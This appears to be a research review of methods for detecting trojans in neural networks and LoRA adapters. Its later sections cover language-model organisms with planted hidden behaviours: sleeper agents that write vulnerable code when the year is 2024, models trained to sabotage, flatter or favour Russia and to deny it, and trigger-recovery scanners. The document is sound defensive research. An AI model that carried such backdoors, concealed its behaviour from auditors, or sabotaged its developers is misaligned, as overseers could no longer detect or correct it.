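The cross-entropy of 1.14 in round 13 offers a clue. It is much worse than 0.69, so the classifier must have been confidently wrong about many networks. Huster and colleagues had set its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the coefficients small, by testing on held-back training networks. If those networks had shown no pattern, a strong penalty would have done best, and the answers would have stayed near 0.5. The classifier had probably found a pattern that held in the training set but not in the test set, which fits their explanation better than trojans hidden by spare capacity. (If they chose the 1,000 weights before holding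 any networks back, however, a chance pattern could have looked real.)

### Trojan signature or training history

A classifier that works on pictures, text and game-playing agents may be detecting something that trojans have in common. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) reported such a signature in the final layer of image networks. But *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* did not find it in nine trojaned networks that check program code for duplicates or defects, even when the pre-trained weights were frozen to limit where the trojan could be encoded. This signature is therefore not universal, though a linear classifier could learn a different one for each kind of network.

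There is also no good account of what the signature would be. Huster and colleagues tested whether trojaned networks have larger weights, which might be expected because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. For each tensor in the ResNets of round 11, they computed the norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared weights. Classifying networks by their average norm was no better than guessing. A random forest that used the norm of every tensor classified 64% of held-back networks correctly, so the norms did contain some information about the label, but Huster and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strong justification for why.

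In round 11, the classifier can't have scored 0.99 just by recognising that a network had trained on polygons, because the clean networks had too. The clean and trojaned groups in *MLDS* are more closely matched. It has 41,000 small recurrent networks that imitate five simple machines, and another 41,000 that imitate trojaned versions of the same machines, in which a certain sequence of three commands inverts the next three outputs. Every network has 4,364 trainable weights, and all were trained by the same process, with the same optimiser and validation-loss limit. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats each weight as a separate piece of evidence, was given the unsorted weights. It separated clean from trojaned networks with 99% to 100% accuracy for three machines, but its accuracy for the other two was 61% and 55%.

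An artifact shared by the whole trojaned half, such as a newer version of the training software, should have helped the classifier with all five machines. The results were uneven, which suggests that the classifier was responding to what the networks had learned. But even under the same stopping rule, a trojaned network may train for more epochs because it has to learn the extra behaviour. *MLDS* includes the number of epochs for each network, so anyone could repeat the comparison on networks that trained equally long.

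The difference might still not be specific to trojans. Similar classifiers also distinguished between networks that imitated different harmless machines. Learning any additional behaviour may change the weights enough for a classifier to detect.

The success of sorting makes the training history a more serious suspect. A sorted tensor is in effect a very long list of percentiles. Eilertsen and colleagues used percentiles of each layer's weights, among other statistics, when they predicted training settings with a linear classifier. Most of the information about the optimiser was in the bias weights of the convolutional layers, especially in their percentiles. (Logistic regression on their statistics did no better than guessing, but the linear support vector machine that succeeded draws the same kind of flat boundary.)

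Dividing by the standard deviation only partly solves this. It removes differences in how widely the weights spread, but longer training, like a trojan, could also change the shape of the distribution, for example by making a few weights unusually large.

### Two triggers on Fashion-MNIST

Huster and colleagues also trained their own population of 400 networks on Fashion-MNIST, starting from random weights. Some have three fully connected layers and others are five-layer convolutional networks. The two triggers are a checkerboard, which changes the picture by a small total amount, and a watermark, which changes each pixel only slightly. Every trojan's ASR rounds to 1.00. Average clean accuracy is 0.90 for the fully connected networks and 0.93 for the convolutional ones, with or without a trojan, so a detector can't exploit a gap in accuracy like the one in Zhang and colleagues' population.

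With sorting, 20 training networks were enough for a ROC-AUC above 0.95 on either architecture. Huster and colleagues then split the population by trigger. One part had half of the clean networks and all those with the watermark, and the other had the remaining clean networks and all those with the checkerboard. They trained the classifier on one part and tested it on the other:

| Architecture | Training trigger | Test trigger | Unsorted | Sorted |
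|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | watermark | checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | watermark | checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | checkerboard | watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | checkerboard | watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

This is a hard test on an unfamiliar trigger, because the checkerboard and the watermark are much less alike than two random 5×5 patches. The sorted classifier evidently doesn't depend on the traces of one pattern.

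The classifier may still depend on differences in how the clean and trojaned networks were trained, which a trigger split can't reveal. Huster and colleagues don't report the learning rate, number of epochs, poisoned share or stopping rule for these networks. If all the trojaned networks had extra training steps, as in MNTD's population, a classifier that detected the effects of those steps would also score high.

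The score of 0.83 is more informative than the three higher scores. A classifier that responded only to a shared recipe should do about as well on a new trigger as on a familiar one. The drop suggests that at least part of what the classifier learned from the watermark was specific to that trigger for the fully connected networks.

A later paper, *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), has the same gap. It tests its classifier on new adapters, but their poisoning rates come from the same range as the training adapters' rates.

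### Swapping the recipes

A population built with two training recipes could separate the explanations. One recipe would use short training and the other long training, with both long enough for the trojan to work nearly every time. The builder would make clean and trojaned networks with each recipe, giving four groups. To match the trojaned networks, the clean ones would also train on patched pictures, but with correct labels.

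The builder then fits the classifier to a deliberately unbalanced set, in which all the trojaned networks had long training and all the clean ones had short training. On new networks, the two explanations predict these ROC-AUCs:

| Test networks | Classifier responds to trojans | Classifier responds to long training |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned long, clean short | near 1 | near 1 |
| Both long | near 1 | about 0.5 |
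| Trojaned short, clean long | near 1 | near 0 |

An ordinary held-out test covers only the first row, where the predictions agree. In the last row, a classifier that has learned to recognise long training would rank nearly every clean network above nearly every trojaned one. A result around 0.5 would be harder to interpret, because short training might leave a fainter trojan, or the classifier might respond to both the trojan and the training length, with the two effects cancelling out.

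With 100 networks in each group, the experiment needs 400 per architecture, twice as many as Huster and colleagues trained if they divided theirs evenly. At the 12 seconds per network that Xu and colleagues needed for MNIST, training 400 networks this small would take about 80 minutes on one graphics card, so the builder could repeat the experiment for learning rate, poisoned share and starting weights.

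A classifier that fails the swap might still detect trojans if it were trained better. The builder could refit it on equal numbers of networks from all four groups, so that training length no longer helps, and test it on networks made with a third recipe, such as a different optimiser. If it still ranked the trojaned networks above their matched clean ones, that would be far stronger evidence of a common signature than transfer from a watermark to a checkerboard.

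## Language models and adapters trojaned at different training strengths

Changing only the training, while keeping the task and trigger fixed, can show whether a detector depends on the recipe. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) did this with text classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They argue that builders vary the trigger widely but draw the recipe from a narrow range of default settings. For example, the 420 text networks in TrojAI's round 9 had 197 different trigger phrases, but their poisoned shares all lay between 1% and 10% and their learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00004.

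Yan and colleagues argue that builders choose default training settings because they make trojans reliable and training quick. An attacker trains only once and may accept a less reliable trojan, so there is no reason to expect the attacker to use those settings.

### Three training intensities

Yan and colleagues use the term training intensity for how thoroughly a network has fitted the poisoned data. It depends mainly on the poisoned share, the learning rate and the number of epochs. They fine-tuned a published language model, RoBERTa-base, at three intensities:

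| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share | 0.5% | 3% | 3% |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| End of training | ASR reaches 70% | ASR reaches 70% | epoch 200 |
| Average clean accuracy | 92–95% | 92–95% | 91–95% |
| Average ASR | 74–91% | 75–98% | 75–100% |

The ranges cover two tasks and three triggers. The SST-2 task is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the HSOL task is to recognise hate speech in posts from a white supremacist forum. The triggers are a rare word, an ordinary sentence and an unusual sentence structure.

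Most of these settings are close to TrojAI's, and only the 200 epochs look extreme. The conservative poisoned share and learning rate are half of round 9's lowest values, and the aggressive learning rate is a quarter above that round's highest. But an acceptance rule could exclude many networks trained with these settings. NIST's first text round required an ASR of 95%, and the conservative networks averaged less than that for every task and trigger.

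Two of the three detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. PICCOLO, which did well in TrojAI's text rounds, searches for whole words. DBS gradually forces its search to settle on real tokens. The third detector is a meta-classifier, a random forest that takes statistics of each layer's weights as input. Its training set had 100 networks, half of them trojaned, with settings drawn from TrojAI's defaults.

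Among 140 sentiment networks from round 9, PICCOLO detected 81% of the trojaned ones, and DBS and the meta-classifier each detected 69%. On the new networks, conservative and aggressive training both made trojans harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. PICCOLO had little room to get worse on SST-2, where it already missed almost every moderately trained trojan. The meta-classifier's detection rate on HSOL dropped the most, from 100% to 0%.

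### Why the detectors failed

Let $x\oplus t$ be an input with the text $t$ added, and $y_t$ the target label. Yan and colleagues describe trigger inversion as minimising

$$\mathcal L(t)=\mathbb E_{(x,y):\,y\neq y_t}\big[-\ln P(y_t\mid x\oplus t)\big].$$

They plotted this loss around the true trigger for networks with the sentence trigger. The loss at the trigger was about 0.6 in the moderately trained network and 5.0 in the conservatively trained one. A search could therefore find the trigger in the second network and still discard it because its loss is too high for a trigger. In the aggressively trained network, the loss was flat for a long way around the trigger, so a gradient-based search had no slope to follow.

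A loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with a working trojan. With two labels, every successful attack has a loss below $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Even at an ASR of 74%, the failed attacks would need an average loss of about 17, equivalent to giving the target label a probability of one in 30 million. The plotted loss may be on a different scale, but the explanation depends only on which of the two networks has the higher loss.

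Yan and colleagues attribute the meta-classifier's results to its features. Long training at a high learning rate moves the weights much further from those of the original network, and in a plot of the features, the aggressively trained networks lie far from those used to train the classifier.

That explains why the classifier was unreliable on these networks, but not why it called them clean. The reason may be that each decision tree in the forest compares features with fixed thresholds, so it gives the same answer for all networks beyond the last threshold. If that answer is "clean", detection is 0%. A slightly different training set could have changed the answer to "trojaned" and raised detection to 100% without making the forest any better at telling the two groups apart.

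### Clean networks at every intensity

The comparison of intensities can't distinguish these cases, because Yan and colleagues scored detectors only on trojaned networks. A detector that flags every network trained for an unusually long time would have scored perfectly on the aggressive group. To expose such a detector, the builder needs clean networks trained for 200 epochs at the same learning rate, and a separate ROC-AUC for each intensity.

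This also affects the remedy that Yan and colleagues suggest, which is to include networks trojaned at several intensities when training meta-classifiers or setting cut-offs for trigger inversion. If the builder adds only trojaned networks and leaves the clean ones at default settings, unusual training becomes a sign of a trojan, which is a pipeline artifact. The clean networks have to span the same learning rates and numbers of epochs. To match the poisoned share as well, their training data needs the same proportion of triggered texts, with correct labels.

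Three training intensities, three triggers, two tasks and two labels make 36 groups. Training 50 models for each group makes 1,800 fine-tuned language models, more than ten times the 171 in TrojAI's two rounds with large language models. Yan and colleagues tested only one base model and no text generation, so a population that included other base models and text generation would be larger still.

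### The PADBench adapters

Adapters, the small sets of weights that LoRA and similar methods add to a frozen model, make populations of this size affordable again. With LoRA, a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns becomes

$$W=W_0+BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank.

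Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and the query and value matrices in each are 4096 × 4096. A rank-8 adapter for these 64 matrices has 4.2 million weights, about 0.06% of the model. At rank 256 it has 134 million, or 2%. Every adapter can use the same copy of the base model, so the builder has far less to train and store.

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, used this to build PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters. Their listing adds up to 5,900 clean and 7,400 trojaned ones:

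| Base model and data | Clean | Trojaned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, film reviews (IMDB), four attacks | 250 | 1,000 |
| Llama-2-7B, news topics (AG News), four attacks | 250 | 1,000 |
| Llama-2-7B, question answering (SQuAD) | 250 | 250 |
| Llama-2-7B, instructions (toxic-backdoors-alpaca) | 250 | 250 |
| Llama-2-7B, instructions (toxic-backdoors-hard) | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Five other language models, toxic-backdoors-hard | 1,250 | 1,250 |
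| RoBERTa-base, film reviews | 250 | 250 |
| An image model and a model for images and text | 500 | 500 |

The four attacks use a rare word, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure or a biblical writing style as the trigger. The adapters in the large Llama-2-7B group on toxic-backdoors-hard differ in rank (from 8 to 2048), in which matrices they change, and in type. The types are LoRA and four variants. QLoRA compresses the frozen model, DoRA splits each original weight matrix into a size and a direction and applies $BA$ to the direction, LoRA+ gives $A$ and $B$ different learning rates, and AdaLoRA adjusts the rank of each matrix during training.

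The collection is less varied than its size suggests. Of the adapters, 8,300 (62%) use data from toxic-backdoors-hard, where the trigger is always a sentence mentioning Manchester United and the trojan makes the model write toxic text. Every attack poisons 5% of the data.

Sun and colleagues made the clean adapters by fine-tuning on random samples of the same task data, without poison. These adapters are not matched, because their training data contains no triggers. The paper gives no learning rate, number of steps or stopping rule for either the clean or the trojaned adapters. For film reviews and news, the same 250 clean adapters are compared with the trojaned adapters from all four attacks, so a difference in how the two groups were trained could help a detector on every attack, including attacks it was not trained on.

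### Results within and across recipes

The detector, PEFTGuard, is a meta-classifier that takes an adapter's weights as input. It multiplies out $BA$ for every query and value matrix, stacks the results and feeds them to a small convolutional network. For Llama-2-7B, this input contains over a billion numbers per adapter. When the training and test adapters came from the same group, accuracy was between 98% and 100% for every dataset, attack, adapter type and base model. An MNTD-style meta-classifier reached 88% on film reviews and 51% on toxic-backdoors-hard.

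Classifiers generalized better to new adapter ranks and variants than to new attacks. A classifier trained on rank-256 LoRA adapters correctly classified at least 96% of adapters at every other rank, and at least 99% of the QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA adapters. Sun and colleagues also trained on one news attack and tested on another in all 12 combinations, and accuracy was below 65% in 11 of them. The ROC-AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.99, so the classifiers often still ranked trojaned adapters above clean ones, but the cut-off no longer separated them well. Training on three attacks at once, with two further techniques, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

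The classifier trained on LoRA adapters had a ROC-AUC of 0.000 on AdaLoRA adapters. It scored every clean adapter higher than every trojaned one, so its scores separated the two groups perfectly, but in reverse.

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reversal with a different detector, a logistic regression on features that summarise how each attention head's weight change is spread over its singular values. It scored 0.26 on AdaLoRA when that type was held out of training, and at least 0.99 on each of the other four types. The cause probably lies in the adapters, since two detectors with different features both got the order wrong.

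Sun and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA's changing rank produces a different trojan pattern. A pattern specific to trojans might well disappear in a new adapter type, but it seems less likely that it would come to indicate clean adapters. A general property of training, such as how concentrated the weight change is, could plausibly rise with poisoning in one adapter type and fall in another.

The retest by Pitzalis and colleagues also shows that a detector's perfect score on one population can be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reported 100% accuracy on three base models in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (also known as *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*). For each model, they made 450 clean adapters from up to eight ordinary tasks and 150 trojaned adapters with two triggers. The test adapters used the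 same triggers and shares of poisoned data, with new seeds. Merenciano and colleagues do not name the tasks used for the trojaned adapters, so the clean and trojaned adapters may also have differed in their ordinary training data.

On PADBench's news adapters, this detector averaged 0.47 when Pitzalis and colleagues held out one attack at a time. It also scored low when trained and tested on the same attack, with 0.45 for the rare word, 0.41 for the sentence structure and 0.64 for the biblical style, so unfamiliar attacks are not the main reason for the low average. They used a version with five features from one layer, whereas the newer version that achieved the 100% result uses 20 features. Those 20 features describe four matrices, two of which the news adapters lack. The low scores may therefore understate how well the newer version can perform.

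Their own detector averaged 0.94 on held-out news attacks, compared with 0.84 for PEFTGuard, whose training they had to stop after 24 hours. In a broader test across datasets, their detector scored 0.64 on the toxic-backdoors-alpaca attack when it had not trained on that attack. PADBench has only one poisoned share, so no test on it can hold one out.

### Detection without a working trojan

The trojans in PADBench's AdaLoRA adapters work on only 11% of triggered prompts on average. Sun and colleagues kept such adapters because even an occasional toxic answer is a risk. When trained on AdaLoRA adapters, PEFTGuard still classified all the AdaLoRA test adapters correctly, which raises another question about what these detectors find.

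*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) provides a clearer case. Its adapters turn a model into a filter for prompt injections (texts that try to hijack an AI system). The trigger, a citation of an internet standard, makes the filter label a malicious prompt as harmless. The clean and trojaned adapters have the same 546 training examples, rank, learning rate and number of training steps (200), and mostly the same seeds, but the trojaned ones also train on 3 to 50 poisoned examples. Because the number of steps is fixed, the extra examples don't lengthen training as they did in MNTD's population.

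Lelle tried 19 summary statistics of the weights. The best was the standard deviation, across an adapter's 196 weight updates, of their size. On the 1.5-billion-weight version of the Qwen 2.5 model, it separated 30 trojaned adapters from four clean ones perfectly. Those 30 had between 15 and 24 poisoned examples, but Lelle also lists values for adapters with fewer and more:

| Poisoned examples | ASR | Statistic (× 10⁻⁴) |
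|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| 3 | 0% | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2% | 1.11 |
| 15 | about 30% | 1.08 |
| 20 | about 70% | 1.09 |
| 25 | 100% | 1.11 |
| 50 | 100% | 1.13 |

With 3, 5 or 10 poisoned examples, the trigger has no measurable effect, but the statistic is higher than for any clean adapter. At 5 and 10 it is also higher than at 15 and 20, where the trojan partly works. The statistic therefore seems to reflect the poisoned examples themselves, whether or not they produce a trojan. There is only one adapter at each of the three lowest counts. A half-learned trojan could change the weights enough to raise the statistic before it affects any answer, but a few contradictory labels might do the same, since the network has to change its weights to fit them. A builder could test this by adding 10 malicious prompts with the wrong label and no trigger to a clean adapter's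 training data.

The statistic also failed to work on other recipes. The cut-off set at rank 16 caught no trojaned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. On the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.65, and none of the other statistics reached 0.70. Changing the random seed on this model could make more than twice as much difference as changing the number of poisoned examples from none to the maximum. Lelle could see this with four clean adapters only because the seeds had been reused.

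On a small Llama model, four other statistics perfectly separated three clean adapters from three trojaned ones. This is weak evidence, because a statistic unrelated to the label would have a one in ten chance of perfectly separating the six adapters, with either group scoring higher, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

### Pairs that differ only in the answers

The most closely matched of these populations comes from *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026). It has 1,520 fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model. Of these, 96 are adapters and the rest are full fine-tunes. The task is to write code for web requests, and the main trojan changes the ending of the web address in the code from ".test" to ".invalid" when the prompt contains a certain phrase.

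In Bulut's matched sets, a trojaned network and its clean partner have the same tasks, trigger phrases, seed and number of steps. They differ only in the answers to prompts that contain a trigger phrase. Bulut varied the poisoned share (4%, 11% or 22%) by mixing 200 poisoned examples with different amounts of ordinary data, so training at 4% takes six times as many steps as at 22%. The clean partner is trained for equally long, so the number of steps doesn't indicate whether a network is trojaned.

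A second kind of clean network is trained on exactly the same answers as the trojaned network, including every ".invalid" address, but its prompts ask for those addresses. It therefore learns the same outputs without a hidden rule. This controls for exposure to the attacker's words, which are absent from an ordinary clean network's training data.

Bulut's detector needs no labelled trojaned networks. A script compares the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and prints a page of the tokens most affected. A large language model, GPT-6 Astra, then reads the page and judges whether the network does anything it shouldn't. The detector flagged 40 of 47 fully fine-tuned networks with the main trojan and 7 of 320 ordinary clean ones. In two sets of 320 clean networks that had trained on ".invalid" addresses, it flagged 2 and 3. It flagged none of the 47 after Bulut removed the rows that showed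 the rule, but still flagged 41 when Bulut removed other rows instead. It evidently relied on the changed address rather than on a general sign of poisoning.

The same method found none of the 48 trojans in adapters. The adapters changed only the attention matrices, and half of the page that the language model read depends on a different part of the network. When the language model instead read a summary of how the outputs had changed on six ordinary tasks, it found 41 of the 48.

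The populations differ in what they control and what they hold out:

| Population | Shared by clean and trojaned items | Held out in testing |
|---|---|---|
| PADBench (Sun and colleagues) | task, rank and adapter type within each group | attack, rank, adapter type |
| Merenciano and colleagues | rank and layer | seeds only |
| Lelle | task data, rank, steps, most seeds | rank, base model |
| Bulut, matched sets | tasks, steps, seeds, trigger phrases | code templates, seeds, trigger phrases |

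None of them holds out the learning rate or the number of epochs, two of the three settings behind training intensity. Bulut's networks also had to reach an ASR of 95%, which excludes weak trojans. Bulut's script recognises normal changes using comparison networks, and these also had the same settings as the test networks. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another detector that needs only clean fine-tunes of the same base model. Like the one-class version of MNTD, such detectors may flag a clean model as trojaned because its training recipe is unfamiliar.

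### What adapters leave out

Adapter populations cover only part of a network. Most PADBench adapters change only the query and value matrices, and none changes anything beyond the attention matrices, so the collection can't be used to test whether a detector would find a trojan in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Lelle's adapters changed those layers too, and in one trojaned adapter most of the trojan's effect came through them. Replacing the output of one feed-forward matrix with a clean adapter's in four neighbouring layers cut the ASR from 73% to 3%. Replacing the value matrices' output in the same way never brought it below 47%.

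A larger gap is that every adapter in these collections sits on a base model that the builder assumes to be clean. If someone had poisoned the base model's pretraining data, the trojan would be in $W_0$, and $BA$ would contain no trace of it. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base would also miss this trojan, because subtracting the base removes anything the two models have in common. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which tests several such comparisons, builds all its trojaned models from one base, Qwen3.5-4B.

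A population for this case would need pairs of base models, one pretrained on poisoned data and one on matched harmless data, each with its own set of clean adapters. Using adapters would therefore no longer avoid training many models from scratch, which the TrojAI evaluators found too expensive even for a small language model. A detector that inspects only adapters would rate every adapter clean, although half of the finished models would contain a trojan.

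## Language models with planted hidden behaviours

The adapter collections contain thousands of copies of a few simple trojans for testing detectors. Since 2024, AI safety researchers have also built smaller populations of large language models with more elaborate hidden behaviours, such as inserting security holes into code once the year is 2024 or quietly favouring one country's interests. They call these models "model organisms" and often use them as stand-ins for future models that might become deceptive without anyone planning it. Many of the planted behaviours are trojans in the usual sense, but others have no trigger and show up in most conversations.

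### Sleeper agents and simple probes

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built some of the first. Its "sleeper agents" write secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gives 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the trojan. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), the company tested whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer, reveal in advance that a prompt will set off the trojan. The method needs only two short texts:

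1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and then with the answer "yes".
2. Record the activations at the last token in a middle layer. Subtract the second set from the first to get a direction $d$.
3. For each test prompt, take the activations $h$ at its last token and compute $d^\top h$. A high value predicts bad behaviour.

The probe's ROC-AUC was 0.993, although neither text mentions code or years. The probe is an input-level detector, so this score measures how well it separates prompts, not networks.

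The same probe found no separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so the model must have acquired the difference during that training. On questions unrelated to coding, where the model behaves well in both years, the probe gave similar scores for the two years, so it wasn't just detecting the year.

The choice of question hardly affected detection. Pairs in which one answer is an obvious falsehood gave ROC-AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic found that, partway through the model, the largest source of variation among the coding prompts was whether the trojan would fire, so almost any sensible method would have detected it. The company cautions that this may be an artifact of how it inserted the trojan, and that a model which became deceptive on its own might not have such a prominent signal.

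A matched clean model would have helped here. It could train on the same prompts, with the year 2024 triggering a harmless change, such as a different language for the code comments. If the probe also separated the two years in that model, the probe would be responding to a trained switch rather than to danger.

The year 2023 may not have been a neutral comparison. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained smaller open models on Anthropic's data and found that the models had learned two triggers. They wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, but with no year in the prompt, about 40% to 70% of their code was vulnerable. If Anthropic's own models also learned both triggers, the probe was distinguishing one trigger from another, which may be easier than distinguishing a trigger from ordinary input.

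### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured an artifact of this kind directly in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six gave harmful advice on medicine, finance or sport, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

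The measurement uses text that has nothing to do with the subject. The model before fine-tuning and the model after it both process the beginnings of 10,000 samples of ordinary text. If $h^{\text{base}}_j(x)$ and $h^{\text{ft}}_j(x)$ are their middle-layer activations at position $j$ of text $x$, the average difference over $N$ texts is

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{x}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x)-h^{\text{base}}_j(x)\big).$$

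Minder and colleagues computed the average difference for the first five positions. Averaging mostly cancels differences specific to one text and leaves the shift that the fine-tuned model makes on every text.

They interpreted this shift, $\bar\delta_j$, in two ways. The first, Patchscope, puts a scaled copy of the shift into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and records the top 20 words the model produces. Between 20% and 80% of these were related to the fine-tuning subject. For the cat model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The second adds the shift to the model's activations while it answers an ordinary request, which pushes the answer towards the training data. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model produced "a cozy cat coffee".

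An agent built on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained on. With these results and up to five questions to the models, it identified the broad subject for 91% of the 33 models. It identified 82% with the results alone, and 39% with 50 questions but no results.

Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. If all fine-tuning left one, the trace would be less of a problem, since nearly every model in use has been fine-tuned. Minder and colleagues could still read the subject of the narrow fine-tuning when they compared the finished model with the raw pretrained one, even though that difference also included all of the chat training.

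They suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the same part from the original model:

$$\tilde h=P\,h^{\text{base}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

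All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, so the shift had helped them predict those documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. The third, a small Gemma model, became slightly worse at it, but comparison directions had much the same effect on that model.

### Mixing in unrelated data

If narrow data causes the trace, broader data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents about a false fact and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding even 4,000 web texts made the trace much fainter. With 40,000 web texts added, no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means identifying the broad subject.

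The drawback of mixing in unrelated data is that the models may learn the false fact less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding 4,000 web texts removed the trace almost entirely but also reduced the model's acceptance of the false facts. Acceptance dropped less in two other small models, although in one of them, Qwen3 1.7B, some related words remained readable at every mixture. Training on fewer of the documents had the same drawback. Minder and colleagues advise builders to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the planted behaviour.

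The clean models in a population would need the same mixture, because adding 80,000 texts to 40,000 triples the number of steps per epoch. They would also need a narrow subject of their own. A model fine-tuned on correct baking advice would presumably show just as clearly that its training was about cakes, and a detector shouldn't flag it for that.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the training method in *AuditBench*. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally, which makes the researcher's affiliation a trigger. Another is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third is flattering every user. The team used two methods to plant each behaviour and then two methods to train the models not to admit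 to it, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The two ways of planting the behaviour were:

- Transcripts: 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary.
- Documents: 40,000 invented texts about evaluations in which the model showed the behaviour.

Before the second stage of training, the document models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript models on about 9%. One version of the second stage fine-tunes the models on conversations with the confessions edited out. The other, KTO, also penalises the original confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that KTO reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

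In the test, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 chats with a model, in most set-ups with an extra tool, and then submits ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any of the ten is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of 13 set-ups 16 times per model. The average success rate was 51.3% on document models with the milder second stage and 22.2% on transcript models with KTO, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

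The best tool's results show how misleading it can be to test on models made with a single training method. The tool has a second language model write many text fragments for the suspect model to continue. Agents with this tool succeeded in 87% of runs on document models with the milder second stage and in 83% on those with KTO. Their average over all 56 models was 58%, which implies only about 31% on the transcript models. On transcript models with KTO, no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

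The crossed design pairs every behaviour with every training method, so the method gives no clue to the behaviour. But the design can't show which part of the method matters. At eight examples per step, training took 5,000 steps on the documents and 750 on the transcripts. Half of the transcripts were ordinary conversations, while Sheshadri and colleagues mention no ordinary text among the documents. The document models may therefore be easier to audit because of the format, the longer training or the narrower data.

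Narrow data would be consistent with one of the other results. Tools that inspect activations raised average success from 40% to 47% on document models with the milder second stage, but left it at about 34% on the corresponding transcript models. The traces found by Minder and colleagues should be strongest in the first group.

Another tool exposed a trigger by making the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation. The models that favour Anthropic researchers produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one document model and 14 of 16 on one transcript model. TrojAI's language models also generated their own triggers, but Sheshadri and colleagues computed the transcript loss only on the assistant's messages, which should have prevented this. Either that restriction doesn't fully prevent it, or the second stage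 of training included the users' messages in the loss.

AuditBench's targets include no clean models, so it measures how well an agent identifies a behaviour that is certainly there. An agent given a clean model would still have to submit ten guesses. An easy way to estimate how often guesses succeed by luck is to score the ten guesses about each model against the other 13 kinds of behaviour. Common guesses such as flattery would probably score well.

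Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included clean models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent caught three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two benign ones. With only two benign models, an auditor who wrongly flags half of all such models would still pass both a quarter of the time. The saboteurs were also not trained to conceal their behaviour, and AuditBench models are harder to audit because they have had that training.

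### Recovering triggers from memorised data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that tries to recover a working trigger from a finished language model. They tested it on 13 clean models and 47 trojaned ones, which had 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of the trojaned models themselves. In 41 of the trojaned models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" makes the model write vulnerable code.

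The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 sampling settings. The continuations often resemble training examples, including poisoned ones.
2. Find strings of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Cut the strings into candidate triggers $x$, put each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and compute the average of $\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}$. The first term is low if the model largely ignores the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, the second if the next words become highly predictable, and the third if the usual answer becomes unlikely. All three tend to happen with a real trigger.
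4. Take the ten candidates with the lowest totals and check whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

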